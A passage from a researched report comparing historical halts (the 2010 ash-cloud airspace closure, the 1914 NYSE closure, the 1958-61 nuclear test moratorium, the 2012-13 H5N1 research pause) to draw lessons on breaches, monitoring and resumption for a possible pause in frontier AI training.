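The CAA's timeline and the NATS updates mention no unlawful flight. Neither is an enforcement record, so some small aircraft may have broken the ban. A secret airline service is hard to imagine, because an airliner needs clearance from controllers and an open airport at each end. Controllers can also see airliners on radar, so they would have detected an unlawful flight within minutes.

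Some aircraft flew legally. NATS allowed emergency flights and, when there were gaps in the cloud, other flights that it coordinated individually. The restrictions applied to controlled airspace, so flying elsewhere did not necessarily break them. On Saturday an operator at Penzance, in south-west England, found ash on an aircraft that had just landed. The CAA recorded this as evidence about the cloud and did not suggest that the flight was illegal.

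The airlines also had little to gain from cheating. IATA's figure of $400 million a day in lost revenue, spread over about 19,000 cancelled flights, is roughly $21,000 a flight. An airline that sneaked one aircraft through would have recovered about that much, while risking its licence and its passengers' lives. A change in the rule would have brought back all the flights at once, and airlines could seek one without breaking the law.

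The airlines had another reason to complain, because EU law required them to look after stranded passengers even though the volcano was not their fault. Ryanair contested this requirement, and the Commission refused to relax it. During the closure, the airlines bore its costs with no promise of help. The Commission proposed relief, such as letting them pay their air traffic charges later, only on 27 April, a week after the reopening.

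Two sociologists at the London School of Economics, Bridget Hutter and Sally Lloyd-Bostock, later studied how this pressure reached the regulators. They interviewed senior staff at the CAA, the Met Office, the Irish regulator and two airlines, and read internal CAA documents. According to Breaking Travel News' *New study reveals economic pressures during 2010 ash cloud*, they found that press coverage first focused on the danger to aircraft but soon turned to the travel industry's complaints. British Airways and Virgin were among the loudest critics. The press blamed the CAA, the Met Office and NATS for the closure and overlooked the international rule that bound them.

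### Did evidence or cost set the new limit?

The CAA insisted that it had based its decision on evidence. In a statement on 21 April (CAA 2010), its chief executive, Andrew Haines, said that "far from being pushed into decisions by airlines or Europe", the agency had led the research itself and had reopened the airspace within five hours of getting the manufacturers' agreement. Nine engine manufacturers publicly backed the new limit. A senior Rolls-Royce executive later said that modern engines could tolerate ten times as much ash as European agencies had assumed.

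Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock thought commercial pressure had forced the change. By their account, the airline industry had failed to respond before the eruption when regulators asked to discuss the ash rules, and manufacturers had an economic interest in protecting the life of their engines. Then, with some ten million passengers stranded, the industry and its regulators rewrote an international safety guideline in days. GHub's *COV6 Ash Forum Summary* records that volcanologists who discussed the crisis afterwards thought the authorities had relaxed the zero-ash rule in response to both several monitoring flights and pressure from the airlines. It adds that scientists had for years been asking the industry for numerical limits.

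Both accounts can be true. Without the daily losses, the manufacturers would probably not have named a figure that week, since years of requests had failed to produce one. But the pressure doesn't seem to have been enough on its own. Ministers had agreed on Monday to reopen, yet the CAA kept much of British airspace closed until the manufacturers agreed on Tuesday. The CAA's defence is weaker for the rest of Europe, where most airspace reopened before all the manufacturers had agreed, though some of it may have been clear of ash by then.

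The evidence for the limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre was thin. BBC News (2010) quoted a scientist who said that early analysis of the research flights showed a peak of 0.4 milligrams, which was twice the old boundary but a fifth of the new limit. The Heathrow to Cardiff flight had followed one of the measured routes, so it probably met nothing close to 2 milligrams, and its safe landing was not evidence that 2 milligrams was safe. The CAA had to rely on the manufacturers' judgement that it was. The manufacturers had reason to be careful, since an engine failure would have been disastrous for them too. A later paper for the ICAO assembly called the new limits "experimental".

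The CAA enforced its new limit when ash returned. Concentrations rose above it from 3 to 5 May, and airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed. But the authorities then relaxed the rule for the second time in under five weeks. From 17 May the no-fly zone began at 4 milligrams, twenty times the original boundary, with extra precautions at lower concentrations.

No airliner crashed afterwards, but this is weaker evidence that the new limit was safe than it seems. The Rolls-Royce executive said that when engineers inspected engines thought to have flown through ash, they usually found no sign of it, so many of the flights may have met too little ash to test the limit. A numerical condition for ending an AI halt could have the same problem if people who want to resume can argue for a looser number and nothing goes wrong straight away.

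The United States closed its airspace even faster on 11 September 2001. After hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered all civilian aircraft to land, and controllers brought down about 4,500 in roughly two and a half hours. Other flights diverted to Canada, where 36 wide-bodied aircraft landed at the small town of Gander, by Alexander's count. Airlines began flying again two days later under tighter security. They had as much reason to want to fly as European airlines did in 2010, but they had no equivalent of the ash limit to challenge, and no test flight could show that the hijackers' accomplices were gone. Much of their lobbying was for money from Congress, which approved $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees within two weeks.

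In both closures, controllers could stop an airliner before it took off, and airlines appear to have obeyed almost completely. This control did not reduce the cost of each day on the ground in Europe, and the airlines cited that cost when they pressed the European authorities to end the closure sooner.

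## The closure of the New York Stock Exchange in 1914

When the New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, it could easily stop trading on its own floor but had much less control over trading elsewhere. Two people can swap a share certificate for cash wherever they meet, without anything like the controller's clearance that an airliner needs for every flight. Within eleven days, a substitute market was forming in the street behind the exchange. The closure lasted about four and a half months, and the substitute market may have helped it last that long.

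### Why the exchange closed

As war broke out in Europe, stock exchanges around the world closed one after another. London shut on the morning of Friday 31 July, leaving New York as the only large market where frightened investors could still sell. American share prices had fallen by about 8% the day before. Noble (1915), who was the exchange's president, describes in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* how brokers arrived that morning with orders to sell at ruinous prices. Thirty-six of the 42 members of the exchange's governing committee met, and a large majority voted to close until further notice. The meeting ended at four minutes to ten, just before the market was due to open.

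Noble insisted that the exchange had acted on its own responsibility. *Birth of the Federal Reserve* (Silber 2003) gives a larger role to the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo. According to McAdoo's autobiography, the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. relayed McAdoo's suggestion to close the exchange at about 9:30 that morning. Noble and McAdoo both had reasons to claim the decision, since Noble was arguing against government control of the exchange and McAdoo was writing his memoirs. But the committee may have voted freely for something McAdoo had also suggested. Noble recalled that the heads of the big brokerage firms had made up their minds the night before.

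The closure was meant to prevent a collapse in share prices and a loss of gold. Banks had lent large sums against shares, so if the shares became almost worthless, brokers would fail and might cause banks to fail too. The United States was on the gold standard, so a European who sold American shares could exchange the dollars for gold at a bank and ship it home. The Federal Reserve, the country's new central bank, was not yet operating and would need gold to back its notes. A pound normally cost about $4.87, and above roughly $4.90 it was cheaper to send gold to London than to buy pounds. On 31 July a pound cost $4.98.

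Silber argues in *When Washington Shut Down Wall Street* that gold was McAdoo's main concern. He doubts that prices would have collapsed. The Consolidated Stock Exchange, a smaller New York market that dealt in many of the same shares, opened for half an hour that morning before it closed too. Of the six stocks that traded there, two rose, two did not move and two fell, by at most 4.4%. But only a few hundred shares of each changed hands, so these prices are weak evidence of what a flood of European orders would have done to the main exchange.

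### The first breaches

The first report of a breach came in a letter dated 1 August, in which the Baltimore Stock Exchange complained that a New York member firm had offered bonds to a Baltimore trust company at a large discount. If an offer counts as a breach, the time to first breach was about one day. The Committee of Five, which ran the New York exchange during the closure, took up the letter on 4 August and asked for the firm's name. In its next letter, three days later, Baltimore asked for the New York exchange to reopen for bonds.

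The rule was unclear on 1 August. The committee did not tell members until 3 August that they had a duty to stop trading elsewhere, and it still allowed absolutely necessary trades if members made them quietly and kept the prices out of print.

That same day an advertisement in the New York Times, signed "New York Curb", offered to buy and sell all classes of securities. The Curb was an outdoor market for shares that the exchange did not list. Its chairman repudiated the advertisement the next day.

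By 11 August the committee had noticed men gathering in New Street, behind the exchange. One committee member joked that the outside market seemed "to consist of four boys and a dog". Before long a crowd was trading there from ten until three every day. A substitute market also appeared in London, and Carey (2015) compiled its daily prices in *Unofficial London Stock Trading During the Stock Exchange Suspension of 1914*.

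The New York exchange's only comparable earlier closure lasted ten days, during the panic of 1873. Noble thought this was too short for a street market to develop, but people still traded shares for cash in the financial district every day, so even a ten-day closure stopped only the organised market.

At its height, New Street had about 35 brokers, who dealt only in cash. Silber (2003), in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, infers that most came from the Curb, where they were used to trading outdoors, and some from the Consolidated. Both organisations had suspended trading, so these brokers were probably defying their own associations, although they had no obligations to the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange's own members mostly stayed away, presumably because it could punish them, but some handled payment and delivery for New Street brokers until the committee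 banned this on 11 August.

From September to November, New Street traded an average of 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day. The exchange had traded about 250,000 a day in the same stocks during the month before it closed, so the substitute market handled 3 to 5% of the usual volume. For a few days in October, when prices were falling, New Street's volume reached an estimated 40,000 shares a day.

### Keeping the prices quiet

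The committee worried less about the trades than about people learning the prices. If a bank accepted a low New Street price as the value of shares it held against a loan, it could demand more security from the borrower, who would then have to sell, pushing prices down further. So the committee urged banks to keep valuing shares at their closing prices of 30 July.

The committee also persuaded one or two large institutions to stop financing New Street trades, and auctioneers in four cities to stop selling securities. The main newspapers agreed not to print regular tables of New Street prices. Some bond dealers did not belong to the exchange and could ignore its orders, but most of them held their bonds with borrowed money. When the committee could not reach an agreement with these dealers, it appealed to the banks, which could call in the dealers' loans.

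One newspaper, the New York Morning Telegraph, did print the prices, usually for between 60 and 110 securities. It covered horse racing and the theatre and had little to fear from Wall Street. But it too gave in to pressure and stopped after late October, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *The Data the NYSE Didn’t Want People to See, 1914* (2014). The committee had been reading the newspaper all along, and Silber found the clippings pasted into the committee's records.

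### How well New Street worked

Those clippings cover 28 trading days between 25 August and 26 October. For each stock they give a bid, the price a broker would pay, and an ask, the price he would accept. The gap between them, called the spread, is the cost of trading immediately. Silber used the 71 stocks that had quotations on at least ten days and usable figures from before the closure. He expressed each spread as a percentage of the midpoint between bid and ask.

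The average spread on New Street was 2.47%, compared with 1.34% on the exchange in the 28 trading days to 29 July. An investor who bought a $100 share and immediately resold it would have lost about $2.47 instead of $1.34. The spread for Reading Railroad, the easiest stock to trade, rose from 0.09% to 0.44%. The spread for the Rumely company was 15.5%, but it had already been almost 10% on the exchange.

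Silber also compared the midpoints with closing prices on 30 July. Average prices had hardly changed by the end of August, but they were about 2.5% lower during September and a little less than 9% lower in the last days of October. The average discount never came close to the 30 or 40% at which refugees in wartime Belgium were selling securities to peddlers, though the Wall Street Journal had compared New Street to that trade. Global Financial Data's reconstruction of the Dow Jones average for the closure reaches its low point on 2 November. *More News from New Street* (Bender and Schneider, 2014) extends Silber's price data to the full nineteen weeks and connects the recovery with growing investor confidence.

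From 12 August the exchange ran a rival service through its Clearing House, where clerks matched lists of shares that members wanted to buy or sell. The exchange allowed no price below the 30 July close, so once shares were worth less than that, sellers there could find few buyers. Silber found that New Street's asking price for the average stock was below the 30 July close on nearly 64% of days. On those days buyers paid less on New Street, and sellers could find buyers there. These figures fit Noble's account, in which business moved to the street when prices fell and returned to the Clearing House when they recovered.

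Silber then tested whether spreads responded to this incentive. Brokers can usually charge less when a stock trades heavily, because they can resell it quickly. The clippings held no record of New Street's volume in each stock, so he used the discount from the 30 July price as a stand-in, on the theory that a bigger discount would draw more trade away from the Clearing House. In 1,816 daily observations, adjusted for each stock's price and past volatility, bigger discounts went with narrower spreads. This result is weaker than it looks, because a higher asking price automatically widens the spread and shrinks the discount. Stocks that had traded heavily on the exchange before the closure also had narrower spreads. Silber attributes this to brokers relying on a stock's reputation for being easy to sell when they had few published prices to go by.

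This evidence doesn't show how many shares a broker would take at the quoted price. A seller on New Street may have been able to get a fair price for a hundred shares but found no buyer for ten thousand. Still, the market seems to have worked well for small domestic investors who needed cash.

### Reopening in stages

The exchange had announced no specific condition for reopening. The committee promised only to give ample notice and to reopen when it thought the financial situation allowed. In practice it restored trading in stages, starting with the Clearing House.

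| Date | Days since closure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 12 | Clearing House trades at or above 30 July prices |
| 9 September | 40 | Dealers may sell their own bonds to private customers under supervision |
| 24 September | 55 | A committee begins supervising trade in unlisted stocks |
| 16 November | 108 | The Curb reopens |
| 28 November | 120 | Listed bonds return to the exchange floor, with minimum prices |
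| 12 December | 134 | Stocks with little European ownership return, with minimum prices |
| 15 December | 137 | All other stocks return |
| 1 April 1915 | 244 | Minimum prices end |

The early steps were largely concessions to bond dealers, who had become restless by the middle of August, and to companies that needed to sell new bonds or notes in September to repay debts about to fall due. The later steps followed a real drop in the danger. A banker had advised the committee that the exchange could reopen safely once American exports were earning enough to cover what the country owed Europe. In mid-November the pound fell below $4.90 and stayed there, so it no longer paid to ship gold to London.

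Even then, a misunderstanding delayed the return of bond trading by five days. The committee had planned it for 23 November, but called it off when a broker with friends in Washington reported that an official wanted to see the committee's members first. The official later telegraphed that he had never asked for a meeting.

The last step went faster than planned. On 14 December, orders for the stocks still restricted to the Clearing House nearly overwhelmed its clerks, so the committee moved all those stocks to the floor the next morning.

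### Had New Street defeated the closure?

By the middle of August, Americans were selling shares on New Street despite the closure. The closure did much better against the dangers that had prompted it. New Street was too small, and its prices too little known, to set off a wave of demands for repayment. It was also a poor route for gold to leave the country. Silber told Sternbusiness, the magazine of New York University's business school, that Europeans found it difficult to sell there because it was a cash market. He thinks the closure could last partly because Americans could trade there: "If people can trade, they’re not going to be screaming and yelling." Noble, who had tried to restrain New Street, also concluded that it had done more good than harm.

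In early August Congress also let banks issue large amounts of emergency currency, and Silber gives that measure most of the credit for preventing a banking panic. Some gold still left the country. Silber lists October shipments totaling about $6.4 million to Canada, where the Bank of England had opened a depot.

He also argues that the danger of a price collapse had passed by the end of August, which would mean the exchange stayed shut for three more months mainly to protect the gold supply. His evidence is that New Street prices were stable and that foreigners had reportedly sold few shares in U.S. Steel. Noble believed that opening on 31 July would have been a disaster. The New Street prices are not conclusive, because the closure kept out the sellers people feared.

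The New Street brokers needed little more than a pavement and some cash, but the data centres for a frontier training run could not be improvised so easily. Running a copied model or switching to another company's model is closer to the New Street case. The street market still depended on institutions it could not replace. Silber (2005), in the published version of *What happened to liquidity when world war I shut the NYSE?*, concludes that a suspended market can do without a spare trading floor, but that investors still need records of who owns the shares and a way to transfer them. Someone running a copied model on their own chips would need even less cooperation from others.

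## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them in the autumn of 1958. They had signed no treaty, and no inspector could check what the others were doing. Nobody could punish them for resuming tests, whereas the committee that closed the New York Stock Exchange could punish its own members for trading elsewhere. The halt lasted almost 34 months, until the Soviet Union ended it with about two days' notice.

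### Stopping without a treaty

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that supervising a nuclear test ban was technically possible. On 22 August, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty with inspections. He said the United States would suspend its own tests for a year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

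According to Ogle's official history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed that talks would open on 31 October but did not agree to stop testing. Ogle, a scientist who had helped run the American tests, wrote the history for planners who might one day have to resume them. The Soviet Union had not tested since March but resumed in late September. The United States and Britain stopped when the talks opened, although the Americans were in the middle of a series. The Soviet Union continued until 3 November.

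Khrushchev had promised nothing, so these last tests broke no commitment, but they did release Eisenhower from his offer. Eisenhower pointed this out on 7 November in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) but continued the suspension "for the time being", warning that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not stop shortly. The last Soviet test had already taken place four days earlier. If Eisenhower had resumed testing as soon as he could, the halt would have ended within days.

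The American commitment lasted only until the end of 1959, Eisenhower's deadline for a workable agreement on inspection. As the deadline approached, Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for new tests, as Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported. The two sides reached no agreement, and in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" testing from 31 December and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. Five days after the statement, Khrushchev pledged that the Soviet Union would not test unless Western countries did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

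Neither side tested for another 20 months, so more than half of the moratorium came after the American commitment had expired. Either government could then have resumed testing with few legal consequences. Each presumably thought it would gain less from its own tests than it would lose from the tests its rival would carry out in reply.

### What each side could detect

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide because it scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that developed American nuclear weapons, announced the Soviet tests of November 1958 within days. Underground tests were easier to hide. Instruments could detect the tremor, but a small explosion looks much like a small earthquake, and a bomb set off inside a large cavity shakes the ground less.

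Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government regarded inspection as a cover for espionage, and its negotiators also disputed what seismic instruments could do. In February 1960, Eisenhower proposed avoiding the dispute with a treaty that would ban tests only in environments where the parties could already control them effectively (*The President's News Conference*, 1960).

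The two sides also disagreed about inspections. In March 1961, Washington and London proposed cutting the yearly inspections in each nuclear country from 20 to as few as 12, depending on the number of suspicious tremors, along with a three-year moratorium on smaller underground tests, according to Australian prime minister Menzies' *Statement by the Prime Minister*. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and wanted a three-part administration in which it would have a veto. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the parties settled the matter in 1963 by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for on-site inspections.

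Meanwhile, nobody in Washington could be sure that the Soviet Union was complying. The physicist Edward Teller said publicly that it had been testing underground since the moratorium began. When the Soviet foreign minister asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk whether he believed this, Rusk replied that it was difficult to know. President John F. Kennedy, who had taken office in January 1961, appointed a panel of scientists to examine whether the Soviet Union was testing secretly. They reported in August that it could have done so, that they had no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing.

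Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and his colleague Carson Mark doubted that the Soviet Union was cheating. Mark added that any tests small enough to escape notice could not have changed the strategic balance much. If he was right, the moratorium could have survived several secret breaches and still served its main purpose. Some technical advisers had a stake in the outcome, however. Ogle quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a Kennedy aide, on the scientists at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory. They now insisted that underground tests would be inadequate for the United States, although a year earlier they had stressed how conveniently the Soviet Union could test in secret underground.

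### France tests in the Sahara

France was outside the arrangement and exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, two days after Eisenhower's proposal. It carried out three more tests by 25 April 1961. Khrushchev could have treated any of these as grounds to resume testing, because he had made his pledge conditional on Western restraint. France belonged to the Western alliance, although a country testing for the first time was not strictly resuming tests.

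None of the three powers responded to France's test with one of its own. Each had stopped testing in exchange for its main rival doing the same, and France was not part of that exchange. France was also far behind, still learning to build simpler fission bombs when the others already had hydrogen bombs. A Soviet test in reply would have freed the United States to test too, which probably worried Soviet leaders much more than anything France could do. France also gave neither superpower a substitute for its own tests, whereas South Africa had supplied Rhodesia with the fuel the embargo was meant to deny it.

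But the French tests did give the Soviet government a grievance. After the fourth test, its negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, warned that French testing put his country in a situation that "may compel it to resume". Four months later, when the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, it complained that France had tested repeatedly while the Soviet Union held back, and that this put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage against a military bloc.

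This looks more like an excuse than the main cause. The Soviet Union had put up with French tests for over a year, and Khrushchev gave other reasons in private. He told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, on 6 September 1961 that Western threats over Germany had left him no choice, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). Khrushchev and Kennedy were then in a crisis over Berlin, which East Germany had divided with a wall in August. Khrushchev brought up France mainly to complain that people were appealing to him and not to the French. The superpowers would have found it much harder to ignore a country that was about to overtake them.

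### Preparing while complying

None of the three countries had promised not to prepare for tests. Eisenhower had openly said that American weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The two superpowers used this freedom quite differently.

The United States gave up much of its capacity to test. It largely dismantled its Pacific test site, and on 30 June 1961 it dissolved the military task force that had run overseas tests. But in Nevada, it kept contractors and test crews busy and dug tunnels, partly under the name of a research programme on detecting underground explosions. By the end of the moratorium, Nevada had eight or ten sites that could take a full-scale underground test.

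American officials kept this work small because they feared being caught. General Austin Betts, who oversaw weapons testing at the AEC, warned in May 1961 that disclosure might suggest the United States was negotiating in bad faith. In July reporters toured the Nevada site and wrote about the tunnels. Betts then refused a laboratory's request for more construction, because his instructions were to do nothing the press could notice. At the end of August he had still not authorised drilling new vertical test holes, and the order for the special cable that carried measurements out of the ground was still being planned.

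Kennedy moved closer to the limit of the moratorium. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of declassified documents, includes his approval on 7 August for "lifting laboratory experiments to one ton", presumably one ton of explosive yield. He also decided that month to prepare for underground tests without yet committing to hold any.

The Soviet government could prepare without reporters watching. In July, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev told a special meeting at the Kremlin that he had decided to resume testing. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security. At the end of the month Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists were pressing him to test but that he had not yet decided, which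 was probably untrue by then.

It is less clear how long the Soviet Union had been preparing. The Kremlin meeting took place one to two months before the first test, but the Soviet Union then exploded 45 bombs in 65 days, and planning on that scale probably began before the meeting. Kennedy believed the preparations had gone on throughout the Geneva negotiations. If so, the Soviet Union was complying with the moratorium the whole time it was preparing to resume testing.

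### The last days of August

On 28 August the American ambassador in Geneva presented two new treaty proposals. The same day, Soviet radio warned aircraft to stay out of part of Siberia. The warning was a strong sign that an atmospheric test was coming, but it was broadcast only four days before the test.

The Soviet government announced by radio that it would resume testing. Ogle and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* both date the announcement to 30 August, and *Time* put the first explosion 49 hours later. The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the announcement to 31 August, which would mean about a day's warning, but agrees that the first test took place on 1 September. Since the United States and Britain had not tested, the Soviet Union was breaking its own pledge, unless one accepts that French testing had cancelled it. It did not try to hide the breach, so the detection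 lag was effectively zero. The warning did not help Washington, which could neither prevent the test nor match it.

Before ordering American tests, Kennedy joined the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, on 3 September in offering Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that both sides could monitor with the equipment they already had. The Soviet Union tested again on 4 and 5 September. Kennedy then ordered underground testing to resume, telling his advisers, in Schlesinger's account, that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times."

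| Date | Days from first Soviet test | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 1961 | −4 | Soviet warning to aircraft |
| 30 August | −2 | Soviet announcement |
| 1 September | 0 | First Soviet test, in the atmosphere |
| 5 September | 4 | Third Soviet test; Kennedy orders underground tests |
| 15 September | 14 | First American underground test |
| 4 November | 64 | End of the 65 days in which the Soviet Union tested 45 bombs |
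| 25 April 1962 | 236 | First American atmospheric test |

### What the Soviet Union gained by being ready

The Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official list, confirms that American testing resumed on 15 September, ten days after Kennedy's order. Ogle thought this was possible only because of the previous six months of planning, so the United States also benefited from preparing while it complied. But it gained little from the first shot. Betts had told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what they could measure. In mid-August he had estimated that perhaps four of the first tests in the programme could produce significant data.

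By early November the Soviet Union had carried out its 45 tests, including 14 of more than a megaton, the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. One was the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States did not test in the atmosphere until almost six months later. Bradbury had told Kennedy in August that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States if it tested in the atmosphere while the Americans tested only underground. That situation lasted nearly eight months.

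Lack of readiness explains only part of the American delay. On 4 September the AEC's general manager estimated that atmospheric tests of smaller weapons could begin in Nevada within a few weeks, and that tests of larger ones overseas would need at least three months, which meant early December at the earliest. The rest was largely political. Kennedy had wanted to ban atmospheric tests, and Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that early in 1962 he had still not announced whether he would resume them.

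The military value of the Soviet lead is also uncertain. Khrushchev told Nehru that the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many explosions as Britain, America and France together, so it may have been catching up more than pulling ahead. Still, because the Soviet Union had prepared a full series of tests before it broke the halt, it gained several months of testing that the United States could not quickly match.

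### Would a halt of weeks have gone the same way?

By 27 August 1961, the day before the warning to aircraft, none of the three powers had tested for nearly three years. This was good evidence that they had had reasons to keep the moratorium, but it didn't show how quickly one of them could resume testing once its reasons changed. Preparing to test was allowed, and much of the preparation was invisible. Kennedy seems to have reached the same conclusion. According to Time, early in 1962 he was insisting that any treaty provide for inspections to detect preparations for tests, as well as monitors to detect the tests. The 1963 treaty included no such system.

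A much shorter halt would have left less time for secret preparation. In mid-June 1961 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, thought it would be extremely difficult to prepare a test before August, about seven weeks away, even though the tunnels and some of the bombs already existed. Recent cable orders had arrived one to four months later than the suppliers had promised. A government that began preparing on the first day of a three-week halt would probably not have been ready to test before the halt ended.

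This argument is weak because governments usually enter a halt prepared to resume. Both superpowers had been testing days before the moratorium began in November 1958, and the Americans had broken off a series partway through. Their crews were still in place and could presumably have gone back to work quickly. An AI company that had just paused a training run would be in much the same position.

But both sides would have had that readiness, which makes an early break less attractive. The Soviet Union profited in 1961 partly because the United States had let its ability to test in the Pacific decline for almost three years. If Khrushchev had broken the halt in its third week, Eisenhower could have sent his crews back to finish their series, and the Soviet lead would have been days or weeks.

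## The pause in H5N1 influenza research, 2012 to 2013

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days. Like the nuclear powers in 1958, they signed no treaty and accepted no inspections. But many of them depended on public money that a funder could withhold, and nobody had similar leverage over the nuclear powers. The pause lasted just over a year, and the researchers who could work without American money resumed the experiments first.

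### What the researchers stopped

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It did not spread from person to person, and scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Two groups altered the virus and found that it could then pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led the group in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other.

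In December 2011, before either study was published, an expert committee that advises the US government recommended that the journals Science and Nature leave out details that somebody could misuse. People argued publicly about terrorism, accidents, and whether anyone should do this research at all.

Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) announced the pause on 20 January in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*. According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), the signatories would do no research leading to H5N1 viruses "that are more transmissible in mammals", and no experiments with the live viruses that had already spread between ferrets.

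The pause was narrow. The researchers would continue to assess flu viruses that emerged in nature, according to ECDC's *Laboratory created A(H5N1) viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012), a risk assessment by the EU's disease control agency. The pause also didn't cover other types of flu or publication. The advisory committee reversed its position in March, and both studies appeared in full in May and June, while the pause was still on. The pause therefore did nothing to prevent misuse of the published methods.

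The signatories came from at least eight countries, including China and Japan, according to MDedge's *H5N1 Flu Moratorium*. The US government, the world's largest funder of flu research, also supported them. The National Institutes of Health, which had paid for both ferret studies, promised the same day that it and the other US agencies conducting or funding such work would abide by the pause. NIH (2012) called the researchers' decision responsible and flexible.

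The researchers had their own reasons to stop. Fouchier admitted in an interview that the organisers feared governments might stop the work. Within days of signing, Kawaoka wrote in Nature that the research was still urgent, as KFF, a health policy organisation, reported.

### How many laboratories could do the work

Nobody seems to have had an exact count of the people doing this research. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had sponsored the two studies, told reporters, "There aren't a lot of people who are doing that," according to TheBlaze's *Scientists Put Controversial Research With Deadly Lab-Bred Bird Flu on Hold* (2012). The Scientist's *The End of Days for H5N1 Moratorium* reported that experiments of this kind made up about 1% of his institute's flu budget.

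The signatories give a very rough upper figure for the number of laboratories in the pause. The letter that ended it a year later has 40 names and 32 affiliations, but many of these people studied other aspects of flu, and only two groups had set off the dispute. Probably between two and about thirty laboratories could have done the work, plus any that had not signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Minimum Estimate of Number of Labs Influenza PPP Research Enterprise* (2019) estimates the number of such laboratories from their publications, and warns that this method misses unpublished research and some work from Asia. A laboratory that had neither signed nor published could have continued the work unnoticed.

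### Why 60 days became a year

The researchers chose 60 days partly to avoid an open-ended commitment. Fauci, quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), thought the period reasonable "as a start" and expected to re-evaluate it afterwards. Adolfo García-Sastre, one of the organisers, hoped it would be "ample time", according to AFP's *Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt* (2012). Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory committee, correctly thought it overambitious to expect an international plan in two months.

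| Date | Days since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2012 | 0 | 39 researchers announce a 60-day pause |
| 16–17 February | 27–28 | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommends an extension |
| 20 March | 60 | The original term runs out |
| 31 July | 193 | Fauci urges researchers to continue the pause |
| 9 October | 263 | Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka call for its end |
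| 17–18 December | 332–333 | The NIH discusses its draft funding rules with researchers |
| 23 January 2013 | 369 | The signatories end the pause, but not for US-funded work |
| 21 February | 398 | The US government issues its funding rules |

Before the pause's first term was half over, 22 experts, most of them flu researchers, agreed at the WHO meeting in Geneva that it should continue until there was a system for reviewing safety and security, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Nine months into the pause, the lead researchers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, wrote in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that "the relevant authorities" had to clarify the conditions for further research as quickly as possible. The pause no longer had an end date, and ending it now depended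 on governments that worked at different speeds.

Those governments had to decide how secure a laboratory must be, and they reached different answers. Canada required the highest level of containment. Dutch advisers told their government in March that the next level down was still adequate, given the extra precautions Fouchier's laboratory already took. The United States was also deciding which experiments to fund and whether to tighten the rules on who could hold the virus.

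Even Fauci could not say when the process would finish. In June he told reporters that officials were still working out broad criteria for acceptable experiments, according to CIDRAP News' *DURC policy in flux in the wake of published H5N1 studies*. At a New York conference at the end of July, he asked researchers to continue the pause until the principles had been openly debated. He also described a planned government-wide body to oversee risky research, though it was unclear whether the pause could end before that body existed. He hoped to see it by the end of the summer but added, "I don't control it," according to CIDRAP News' *Fauci urges continuing pause on risky H5N1 studies* (2012).

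At the same conference, Fouchier argued that the original conditions had already been met. He said some signatories took no American money and worked in countries that planned no new rules, so they had no reason to wait. Robert Webster, another prominent signatory, wanted the pause to continue.

By October the disagreement went beyond timing. CIDRAP News' *Experts ponder H5N1 research moratorium issues* (2012) summarises a set of commentaries in the journal mBio. Two infectious disease experts at Harvard wanted the risks and benefits compared explicitly before anyone funded such work. Fauci accepted that participants in the discussions might conclude that some experiments should never be done. Fouchier and his co-authors replied that the wider questions applied to all infectious disease research, and that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide.

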